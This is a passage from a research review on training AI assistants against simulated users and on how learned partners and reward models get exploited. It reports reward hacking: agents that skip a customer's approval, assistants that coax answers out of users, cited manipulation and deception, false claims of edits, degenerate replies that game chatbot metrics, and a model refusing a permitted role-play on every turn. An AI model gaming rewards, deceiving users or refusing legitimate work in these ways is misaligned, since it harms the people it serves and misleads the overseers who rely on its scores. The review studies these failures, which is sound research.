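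They infer the exploit from the curves and don't quote any conversation that shows it. Narrow practice could have produced similar curves, because an agent that hears few variations of each answer may gradually lose the ability to handle others without having found anything to exploit. The paper's standard training also had no penalty for drifting away from the original model, which may have made this forgetting easier. And GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the fall doesn't show how the agent would have done with people.

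LOGIGEN's best agent solves 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from, but both figures come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulated user the agent trained with. The score is probably not badly inflated, because the agent trained at a temperature of 1.0, the setting at which performance held up with GPT-4.1 in the experiment. Still, many of the published scores listed beside it come from tests with GPT-4.1.

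*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in a smaller cross-partner test. One agent trained with the language model gpt-oss-20b as the customer, and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outperformed the other with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller simulator and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, these advantages had disappeared. All the differences were within the noise, and each agent had only one training run.

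This doesn't contradict LOGIGEN's result, because Bao and colleagues trained each agent on only about 5,000 conversations. If Zeng and colleagues used their standard batch size, their agent had trained on roughly 300,000 conversations before its score began to fall. The two gpt-oss models also come from the same developer and presumably behave alike in many ways.

### The same assistant with different simulated users

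Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small, three-billion-parameter language model as general chat assistants, each with a different simulator. All the simulators in the main comparison ran on the same larger model, so they differed only in how the researchers had set them up.

The plain role-playing simulator writes every message, guided only by a goal and general instructions. Another version opens each conversation with a real user's message and starts role-playing from the second message. A third keeps the real openings and adds a personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on about 269,000 real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also starts from real opening messages.

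A practice conversation lasts at most five exchanges. Two language models then rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. Their rubric covers whether the replies meet the user's goal, contain enough useful information and are clear. Unlike the assistant, these models know the user's goal. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

In the test with people, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

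| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with plain role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the plain role-playing simulator brought no improvement that people noticed, although the interval includes both a small gain and a small loss. This is a milder failure than in *Deal or No Deal*, where the trained negotiator scored lower with people than the imitator it started from.

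The human study compares two simulators that differ in two ways, because the plain role-playing simulator also invents its opening messages. WildBench, a benchmark made from 1,024 real conversations, helps separate the two differences. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three language models that had no part in training check it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained assistant. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, personalities to 61.3% and the fine-tuned simulator to 68.4%. Real openings therefore account for about a third of the difference between the plain role-playing simulator and the fine-tuned one, at least on this benchmark.

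Using a more capable model to role-play users did not help much. When the simulator with personalities ran on a newer 32-billion-parameter model, the assistant trained against it beat the untrained assistant 63.3% of the time, not significantly better than the earlier 61.3%. A fine-tuned simulator of the same size raised the win rate to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

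The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the plain role-playing simulator. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The participants only did writing tasks, so their preferences may overstate the benefit for other uses.

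### How much of the gain carries over

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with every simulator. The table gives the judges' average scores, from 0 to 100. The last column is for an assistant that trained without a simulator. It received real conversations up to some point and wrote only the next reply, which the same judges scored.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real openings and personalities | Trained with fine-tuned | Trained without a simulator |
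|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Role-playing, real openings and personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Second fine-tuned, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because a cooperative user raises any assistant's score. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator scored 20.0 points higher than the untrained assistant when tested with that simulator, and 12.0 points higher when tested with the fine-tuned one. About 60% of the gain therefore carried over to a very different simulator that it had not trained with. However, people did not prefer this assistant to the untrained one.

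The cross-partner test ranks the assistants correctly. With the fine-tuned simulator, the untrained assistant scores lowest, and the assistant trained with that simulator, which people preferred, scores highest. But a developer who saw a 12-point gain with an unfamiliar simulator would reasonably have expected people to notice some of the improvement.

### Exploitation, narrow practice or overfitting to the judges

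The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator hardly does better with that simulator than the other assistants do. In the first row of the table, the assistant trained without a simulator is only 0.7 points behind it, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator is slightly ahead. The gap should be larger if the assistant had learned tricks that work only on the role-playing simulator. Nearly all of the 20-point gain was therefore available without training with this simulator. By contrast, KataGo's adversary beat a program that ordinary strong players could not beat.

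This is fairly good evidence that exploitation of the simulated user was not the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. All the trained assistants scored close to 88 in that row, so the judges may have been unable to tell them apart, and similar scores can come from different behaviour.

More of the results are consistent with the assistants having had too narrow a range of practice. Assistants that train with cooperative role-playing users get little practice with people who withhold information or make ambiguous requests. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with a role-playing simulator that used real openings. The first assistant's lead grew as conversations got longer when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator did. In the human study, the first assistant's win rate also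 tended to rise in later turns.

A result by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, suggests why length matters. Let $\delta_i$ measure how much the simulator's next message at turn $i$ differs in distribution from a real person's, averaged over the conversations that people would have with assistant $\pi$. If no turn can earn or lose more than $R_{\max}$ points, the scores with people $h$ and simulator $u$ satisfy

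$$|J(\pi,h)-J(\pi,u)|\;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i ,$$

where $H$ is the number of turns. An error in the first turn counts $H$ times because it can affect everything that follows. If the error $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the right-hand side is $R_{\max}\,\delta$ times 15 for five turns and times 55 for ten. This is only an upper limit, so the actual gap may grow much more slowly. The errors also depend on the assistant. A simulator that is accurate for the untrained assistant can become inaccurate as training leads it into unfamiliar conversations.

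Overfitting to the judges, unlike narrow practice, could explain why the judges' scores showed a 12-point improvement with the fine-tuned simulator while people saw none. The scores in the cross-partner table apparently come from the same two judges that set the reward in training, so every trained assistant had learned to produce what those judges score highly. Participants often found the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator thorough and polished, but also stiff and full of bullet points. One who chose the untrained assistant explained that its "responses are straight to the point". With the new judges on WildBench, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator met only slightly more of the requirements than the untrained one (53.6% versus 51.1%).

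The judges can't be the whole explanation either, because the assistant that people preferred had trained with the same judges. Most plausibly, all the trained assistants scored higher because they learned the judges' preferences, and differences in how they practiced then separated them. New judges could score the conversations behind the cross-partner table to check this.

The real conversations may also have helped more than the simulator built from them. On WildBench, the assistant trained without a simulator was about level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench favours the first assistant, because it had practised exactly this task of writing one reply to a real conversation. In the cross-partner table, it is between 0.9 and 2.2 points behind in every row. Participants never tried this assistant, so the human study doesn't show how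 much simulated conversation adds to real data.

Suh and colleagues kept the version of each assistant from around the point where its training reward stopped rising, so their experiment was not designed to catch the kind of late decline that LOGIGEN reports. Longer training might have made the assistants worse with people, as happened to the low-temperature agent with GPT-4.1.

The fine-tuned simulator also has weaknesses. It sometimes repeated its previous message, so the researchers had to detect repeats and generate new messages. They also warn that an assistant could steer the conversation into situations not covered by the simulator's training data, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic, and exploit those replies.

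### Quirks that an assistant could exploit

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated customers with real ones, which shows what an assistant could exploit in the simulators. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators acted as customers for the same GPT-5.2 agent in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The table shows how often some habits appeared in the customers' messages.

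| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| contain at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give all the relevant details early, while people wait for the agent to ask. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name and postcode, plus the order number if they had it. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. The customer simulated by GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said they didn't remember the order number, and finished in three.

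The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which shows that most general-purpose models are easier customers than people. The researchers did not train the agent with any of the simulators, so the gap is not itself exploitation. But an agent trained with one of these models could come to depend on having easier customers without anyone noticing.

The people may themselves have been somewhat too cooperative. They were acting out a written task rather than solving a problem of their own. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly. Carroll and colleagues had similarly left out uncooperative participants in the kitchen game.

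The reward determines which quirks of a simulated user would help an agent. In one airline task, the simulated customer asked about a New York to Chicago trip. The agent said the reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, and the customer told it to go ahead and add three bags anyway. A person given the same task rejected the agent's proposed changes and repeated "Wrong reservation". If the reward comes from a program that checks the final database, an agent gains nothing when a customer agrees to the wrong change, because the database is then wrong, but it does gain when a customer volunteers information.

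Agreeable simulated customers are a bigger problem when a language model sets the reward. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like it seemed and 18% for overall performance. A simulated user that also graded the conversation could therefore reward an assistant for service that people would rate much lower.

The database check also often disagrees with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement comes from cases where the agent correctly refused a request that the rules didn't allow, which a pass-or-fail score can't represent. Even if the simulated customer were perfectly realistic, an agent could still raise its score in ways that customers don't value.

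The comparison seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' findings on fine-tuned simulators. The researchers rated how closely each simulator resembled people on an index from 0 to 100, which covers behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings given afterwards. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Four models fine-tuned to act like users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, yet it sometimes introduced itself to the agent as a customer service agent.

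The tasks probably explain most of this conflict. A simulated customer in these tests has to follow detailed instructions about orders and preferences, and a model fine-tuned on open-ended chats may be bad at that. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle in such tasks for the same reason. Also, one study measures how closely simulators resemble people, while the other measures how well assistants do after training with them. Nobody has yet shown that the index predicts how useful a simulator is for training.

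### Actual exploits

Bao and colleagues provide the clearest case of a learned shortcut. They replaced some of the customer's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. Sometimes the missing sentence was the "yes" that approved a change to an order. The untrained agent asked again in 74% of these cases and went ahead with the change in 18%. After training with a customer whose messages always arrived complete, the agent went ahead in 78%.

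In this training, the reward depended on the final database, so waiting for the customer's approval earned nothing. If the simulated customer nearly always approved, as such customers tend to, skipping the wait wasn't penalised either. A real customer might have said no. The test doesn't show that the agent would ignore a refusal it could read, and the reward contributed at least as much to the behaviour as the simulator did. Even so, the test measured a change in behaviour from before to after training, which is more direct evidence than a falling curve.

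Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe a simpler way for assistants to exploit simulated users. They say that simulators guided only by a prompt often accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and that assistants learn to exploit this. In their own training setup, the simulated user knows the correct answer, and the reward depends on how the assistant's final reply compares with it. An assistant could then earn reward by getting the user to reveal the answer instead of solving the problem.

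None of these accounts quotes a conversation with an exploit as strange as a goalkeeper that wins by wriggling on the ground. One reason may be that the robot adversaries began with random movements and could settle on anything that worked, while these assistants began as fluent language models. The assistants' shortcuts are also easy to miss. Skipping a confirmation looks efficient, and an agent that has learned how to get hints from one particular model may seem to ask good questions.

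Suh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues for the finding that language models optimised for simulated users' feedback can learn targeted manipulation and deception. The reward there is the simulated user's approval, so the assistant can increase its reward directly by influencing the user. It could not do so if the reward depended on a database check.

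## 2025 to 2026: Making simulated users harder to exploit

Developers can try to make a simulated user harder for an assistant to exploit by making it behave more like a person, or by changing it before the assistant learns its quirks. Researchers tried both approaches in 2025 and 2026. So far the evidence is better for realism than for changing the user, but nearly all of it comes from tests with other simulators. Unlike Suh and colleagues, these researchers did not have people try the finished assistants.

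### More realistic frozen simulators

*MIMESIS*, by researchers mostly at Meta, built a better simulator and kept it frozen while the assistant trained. The researchers first trained a nine-billion-parameter language model to predict the user's next message, using 21.2 million examples from human conversations. They then taught it to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations whose participants had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies.

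Finally, the simulator learned through reinforcement learning to act out 13 awkward user habits that a language model had identified in the same conversations. Some users, for instance, judge an answer by a standard they never mentioned, add requirements halfway through or decline to answer a clarifying question. In a third of the practice conversations for these habits, the simulator had no habit to act out, so that it wouldn't learn to be difficult all the time.

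The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with the MIMESIS simulator, on five kinds of task. They tested both agents on these and three new kinds of task, using nine language models as users, none of which either agent had trained with. The untrained agent averaged 18.5 points, the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 and the one trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher than the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine users. Even with GPT-5.6, presumably a close relative of GPT-5.5, it scored 31.1 against 26.9.

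These results suggest that freezing a simulator does not by itself ruin training. Even the agent trained with GPT-5.5, an ordinary role-playing simulator, improved considerably with users it had not encountered in training.

All nine users tested the same two trained agents, so the advantage of the more realistic simulator is less certain than it would be if nine separately trained pairs had produced the same nine wins. If one training run happened to go well, its agent would score well with every user. The gain also varied by task. Averaged over the nine users, replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS in training raised the score for working out a hidden rule from 6.3 to 20.5. The score for clarifying vague requests, which neither agent had practised, rose from 165 to 193 (each task has its own scale). Scores hardly changed in travel planning and customer service, and didn't change in lateral-thinking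 puzzles.

The simulator may train agents better partly because it makes tasks about as hard as people do. Across levels of task difficulty, an agent's success rate with MIMESIS differed from its rate with people by 6.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. The imitation is still far from perfect, since a language model in another test could tell MIMESIS conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

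The team got a further gain, to 31.1 points on average, by using the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulator's thoughts and messages and notes how the agent could have replied better. Training then reinforces the words in the agent's reply to which a copy of the agent assigns a higher probability after reading the note. The thoughts are only the simulator's guesses about what a user would think, so its quirks might also influence the agent through them. The higher scores with all nine unfamiliar users suggest that this wasn't a serious problem here.

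### A simulated user that also gives the reward

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) also uses the simulated user as the judge. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply, with a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The assistant's reward is the average rating over the conversation. Training this way takes less than half as much compute as training with a separate judge model.

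The simulator learned from about 130,000 real conversations that users had not rated, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read them and guessed what each user had thought. On 909 other conversations that people had rated, the smallest version's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the human ones, compared with 0.24 for an untrained role-playing model of the same size. For the largest version, the improvement was small (0.38 versus 0.34) and not statistically significant.

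The researchers then trained a small assistant in five ways and tested it on WildBench, the benchmark with lists of requirements that Suh and colleagues also used.

| Simulated user in training | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | separate judge | 40.6% |
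| Fine-tuned with hidden evaluations | separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden evaluations | its own ratings | 41.4% |

All three simulators stayed frozen, and all five trained assistants improved by at least 11 percentage points. The choice of simulator and reward changed the result by less than two points. Even that small advantage is doubtful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the final replies. An assistant trained on ratings modelled on Gemini's estimates may simply have learned to write replies that Gemini scores slightly higher.

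This method makes training cheaper, but it may not make the simulator harder to exploit, because an assistant can raise its reward just by pleasing the simulated user.

More realism can make this worse. *MIMESIS* gives an example in which an assistant tells an English learner that it has added missing commas when it has added none. The real user thanked the assistant, and so did the realistic simulator, while three leading general-purpose models playing the user pointed out the mistake. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could therefore get away with confident errors more easily when the simulator is realistic. Developers wouldn't want this, though it wouldn't count as simulator exploitation, because the same errors would also get past real people.

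### Calibration without human data

Wang, Yuan and colleagues call their method calibrated interactive reinforcement learning. They calibrate the simulator by fine-tuning it, then freeze it before the assistant starts training. They tested the method on mathematics tutoring and on document editing, where the score measures how closely the final text matches a target text.

| Assistant | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
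|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Trained on fixed conversation histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Trained with calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made the assistant clearly worse at editing, which is some of the strongest evidence that a badly chosen frozen user can do harm. Its conversations also grew from about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4,000. The assistant trained with the calibrated simulator didn't get worse, but it scored hardly better at editing than the one trained on fixed histories, given that repeated runs varied by one or two points.

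The paper describes calibration as imitating real people, but in these experiments the simulator imitated conversations in which a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The results therefore show that replacing a weak simulated user with a small imitation of a stronger one can help. They don't show that the new simulator was closer to real people, and no people took part in the tests.

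### Changing the user during training

An assistant trained against a frozen simulator has unlimited time to find the simulator's weaknesses. *EAU* cites a 2026 study by Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, which trains the simulated user along with the assistant so that the assistant doesn't overfit to one fixed behaviour. *EAU* itself uses a coding agent, called a meta-agent, to change the user. The agent reads the training logs and conversations at regular intervals and can edit the simulated user, the tasks, the rewards and the training settings without stopping the run.

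To make the simulated user editable, the researchers combined a language model with explicit rules, for example about how many facts the user reveals in one reply. A mixing setting determines how often the rules, rather than the language model, control the user.

In one benchmark, the assistant writes a Python function from an incomplete description and can question a simulated colleague who has seen the finished code. The assistant trained with the meta-agent succeeded on 60.0% of tasks, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method and 20.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini played the colleague in this test, but a smaller model usually played that role in training.

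The log of changes contains little evidence that changing the simulated user produced this gain. During the two full training runs on this benchmark, the mixing setting stayed at half rules and half language model. The meta-agent reversed its changes to two of the user's rules, and its changes to a third had no measurable effect. It also found and fixed a faulty counter that had deadlocked 41% of conversations, and such repairs may well explain more of the improvement than any change to the user. In a separate test with ordinary reinforcement learning, the half-and-half user raised success only from 20.0% to 21.3%, a difference well within the noise.

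The two reversed changes had made the simulated colleague easier to exploit. When the meta-agent let the colleague reveal three facts per reply instead of one, some replies gave away the reference solution. When it let the colleague volunteer information more often, the assistant got further in its tasks, but the rate at which it asked questions fell from 40% to 26%. Someone who saw only the success rate would have kept the second change, but the meta-agent also read the conversations and tracked how often the assistant asked questions.

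The safeguards in *EAU* limit each setting to a permitted range and block harder tasks until the assistant succeeds in 80% of recent attempts. None of them compares the simulated user with a human one, so nothing keeps the simulated user realistic as it changes.

A simulated user that learns during training also needs a reward, and the obvious choices make it behave less like a human. Rewarding it when the assistant fails can teach it sabotage, as happened with adversarial partners in the kitchen game. Rewarding it when the task succeeds teaches it to be compliant. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) criticise a 2022 simulator for this second problem and instead reward their own for being hard to tell apart from real users.

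### Simulators trained to pass as human

Zhu and colleagues work on Ash, a mental health support chatbot. They fine-tuned a language model on up to 160,000 sessions with its real users, then improved it in three rounds. In each round, they trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. After every user message, the discriminator gives a probability $p_t$ that the session is real, and the message earns

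$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}} .$$

A message that raises the probability from 50% to 60% receives a reward of 0.41, and one that raises it from 90% to 99% receives 2.40. The researchers took the two messages with the lowest rewards in a session, sampled eight alternatives for each, and trained the simulator to prefer the best alternative to the worst. They then trained a new discriminator on sessions from the improved simulator.

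Retraining the discriminator matters because the simulator can exploit it, just as an assistant can exploit a simulated user. Zhu and colleagues expected that a simulator trained for a long time against a fixed discriminator would learn to produce whatever the discriminator mistakes for human. They argue that their method prevents this because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons and faces a new discriminator in the next round. A safer claim is that the method limits exploitation. The alternative chosen as the best of eight may still exploit an error in the discriminator, but the simulator cannot keep searching for stranger errors within a round.

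After fine-tuning alone, team members picked the real session out of a pair 67% of the time. After three rounds, this fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 pairs per simulator, each figure has a sampling error of about five points.

More usefully, Zhu and colleagues tested how well each simulator predicts chatbot failures. They ran 14 chatbot versions with each simulator, used GPT-5 to count problematic replies, and compared the counts with those from real conversations. The correlation between simulated and real failure rates was 0.53 for the fine-tuned simulator, rose to 0.82 after two rounds, and slipped to 0.78 after the third. Role-playing models were too compliant and exposed too few failures. Zhu and colleagues have not yet trained a chatbot with the improved simulator, so nobody knows whether a chatbot could exploit it.

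In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a fixed judge. It reads a real person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one by that person and one by the simulator. It then gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is much more likely to be human) to 7 (the simulated one is). The simulator's reward is

$$r=\frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6} .$$

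Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same reward. The researchers added this cap because in preliminary runs the simulator had learned to write messages that the judge rated as substantially more human than the real ones. The judge should be unable to tell a good imitation from a real message, so a consistently higher score suggests that the simulator has learned which features raise the score. Training a simulator against a judge can therefore repeat the original problem, since the simulator may exploit the judge just as the assistant may exploit the simulator.

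The cap may not have solved this completely. The researchers asked 360 people to choose which of two messages the real user had written, and collected 600 choices for each simulator in each setting. In chat conversations, people chose the simulator's message 57% of the time, give or take about five points. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so by the reasoning behind the cap, this simulator had become slightly too convincing. This may be because a score of 5 still earns more than an undecided 4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues count the 57% as a success because two other simulators scored 49% and 50%. In online forum discussions, their simulator scored 50%, compared with 41% for one that had only been fine-tuned.

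The people in this test judged single messages, which makes it easier to pass than a test of whole conversations. Zhu and colleagues' discriminator evaluates the session as it develops, so it can detect repeated phrases or an unnatural change of topic. Training an assistant depends on the whole conversation because small errors can add up from turn to turn.

| Approach | What changes | What ties the simulator to people | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
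|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIMESIS* | Nothing once the assistant starts training | Human conversations and participants' reports of their thoughts | Better agents with nine unseen simulators | No test of the agents with people |
| Naous and colleagues | Nothing once the assistant starts training | Real conversations, with ratings guessed by Gemini | Ratings closer to human ratings, at least for smaller simulators | Only Gemini graded the assistants |
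| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | Nothing once the assistant starts training | Only imitation of a larger language model | Editing improves instead of getting worse | No human conversations used for calibration |
| *EAU* | User's rules, tasks, rewards and settings, during training | No comparison with people | 60.0% success at coding with one other simulator | Gain not traced to the changing user |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulator and discriminator, over three rounds | Real sessions in every round | Predicts failure rates of 14 chatbots | No assistant trained with it |
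| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Simulator, against a fixed judge | A real message in every comparison | People mistake its chat messages for real ones | No assistant trained with it |

### Difficult users as a test

Simulators can also play deliberately difficult users to test a finished assistant. The task must remain solvable, or a failure reveals nothing about the assistant. *MIMESIS* describes two earlier projects that follow this principle. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds four kinds of difficult behaviour but still gives the assistant all the information it needs. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for human-like behaviours that keep the original task intact. It also found that training agents on the resulting conversations made them more robust. The adversary in the kitchen game was similarly restricted to choosing partners that were able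 to cooperate.

MIMESIS includes comparable checks in its simulator's training. If the simulated customer withholds information, it must have that information, and if it demands something impossible, the demand must conflict with a written policy. These checks affect the simulator's reward but don't rule out violations.

The simulator can still exaggerate the persona it is given. In one retail task, the customer is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The human playing the customer asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The simulator refused to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer to someone else. An agent that follows the shop's rules can't complete that exchange, so counting the task as a failure would penalise correct behaviour.

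A test can also fail because the simulator refuses to play its role. When Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play someone open to persuasion, it refused on all 672 turns the researchers examined. The test program replaced each refusal with a stock reply and gave no reward, so every agent scored zero, however well it argued.

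## Is a fixed partner a reward model? Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

When Claude Opus 5 refused to play its role, every agent scored zero, which made the test useless but gave no agent an advantage. Errors do more damage in training when they raise some policies' scores more than others', because reinforcement learning then favours those policies.

Developers know this problem from reward models. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a model to predict the choice, and then train an assistant to score well on that model. If the assistant is trained for too long, its score keeps rising while its answers stop improving or get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call the exploitation of a learned simulator "formally isomorphic" to this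 failure, meaning that the two have the same mathematical structure. The mathematics also supports much of the stronger claim that any fixed learned partner works as an exploitable reward model, but the claim does not hold for every such partner.

### How selection favours errors

Let $\epsilon(\pi)$ be the simulator's error on policy $\pi$, so that the simulated score is the real score plus the error:

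$$J(\pi,u)=J(\pi,h)+\epsilon(\pi).$$

Training raises the simulated score, whether the gain comes from real quality or from simulator error. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 policies that all have a real quality of 70, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, or about 16 points, so the best simulated score is about 86 even though the winning policy is no better than the rest. With a million policies, it would be about 94. This happens even though the simulator is right on average and no policy has learned to exploit it.

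Real policies also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If real quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal, with means $\mu$ and 0, a policy with simulated score $\hat x$ has an expected real quality of

$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat x]=\mu+(\hat x-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula for reward models. When quality and error both have a standard deviation of 5, half of the best policy's lead in simulator score reflects real quality. The best of 1,000 policies then scores about 93 with the simulator and about 81 with people. When the standard deviation of quality is twice that of the error, 80% of the lead reflects real quality. Under these assumptions, searching more policies inflates the score but never lowers the expected real quality.

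A rare, large error changes this. Suppose one policy in 1,000 scores 110 with the simulator and 40 with people, while the others vary in quality and error by 5 points each, as before. The developer draws some policies at random and keeps the one with the highest simulated score.

| Policies tried | Average simulated score of the winner | Average real score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
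| 10 | 81 | 75 |
| 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 40 |

With the same simulator, a light search improves the result and a heavy one ruins it. Reinforcement learning improves one policy in small steps rather than drawing policies at random, so it may reach a rare exploit much sooner than this table suggests, or never reach it if no series of small improvements leads there.

### What happened with learned scorers

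Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against each small model, either with reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

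They measured how far the answers had drifted from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the optimised policy's own answers $y$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and its unit is the nat. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the real gain from picking the best of $n$ answers followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

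with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the small model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation.

The formula for expected quality shows that independent normal errors can't produce the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, a scorer trained on examples where longer answers are better may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

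Scorers of single chatbot replies failed in more extreme ways. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tested six automatic scorers whose ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings. For each pairing of a scorer with one of three collections of conversations, they trained the chatbot Blenderbot ten times to maximise the score and kept the highest-scoring run. The chatbot learned to copy the other speaker's words, to give one fixed reply whatever the conversation, or to fill a fixed template with copied words. In 15 of the 18 pairings, the resulting strategy outscored human-written replies.

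| Scorer and conversations | Learned strategy | Score of strategy | Score of human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT, PersonaChat | One string of symbols and swear words | 0.813 | 0.002 |
| MAUDE, Dailydialog | One friendly remark and a question about a car | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| USR retrieval, Dailydialog | Copying the other speaker | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| USR masked language model, Empathetic Dialogues | One statement about not knowing what to do | 0.912 | 0.384 |
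| USR combined, Dailydialog | Template with copied words | 7.09 | 7.90 |

The combined scorer, which merges the two other USR scores, was the hardest to exploit, but it still rated plain copying above human replies. These strategies are as odd as the goalkeeper that won by wriggling on the ground. They show that a scorer can agree well with people on ordinary replies and still be easy to exploit.

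Both experiments used much older language models, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less each time. Gao and colleagues predicted something similar from their formula for reinforcement learning. If $k$ fresh reward models share the training equally, the extra gain is proportional to $\log k$, so going from one to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

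Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given amount of human feedback can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

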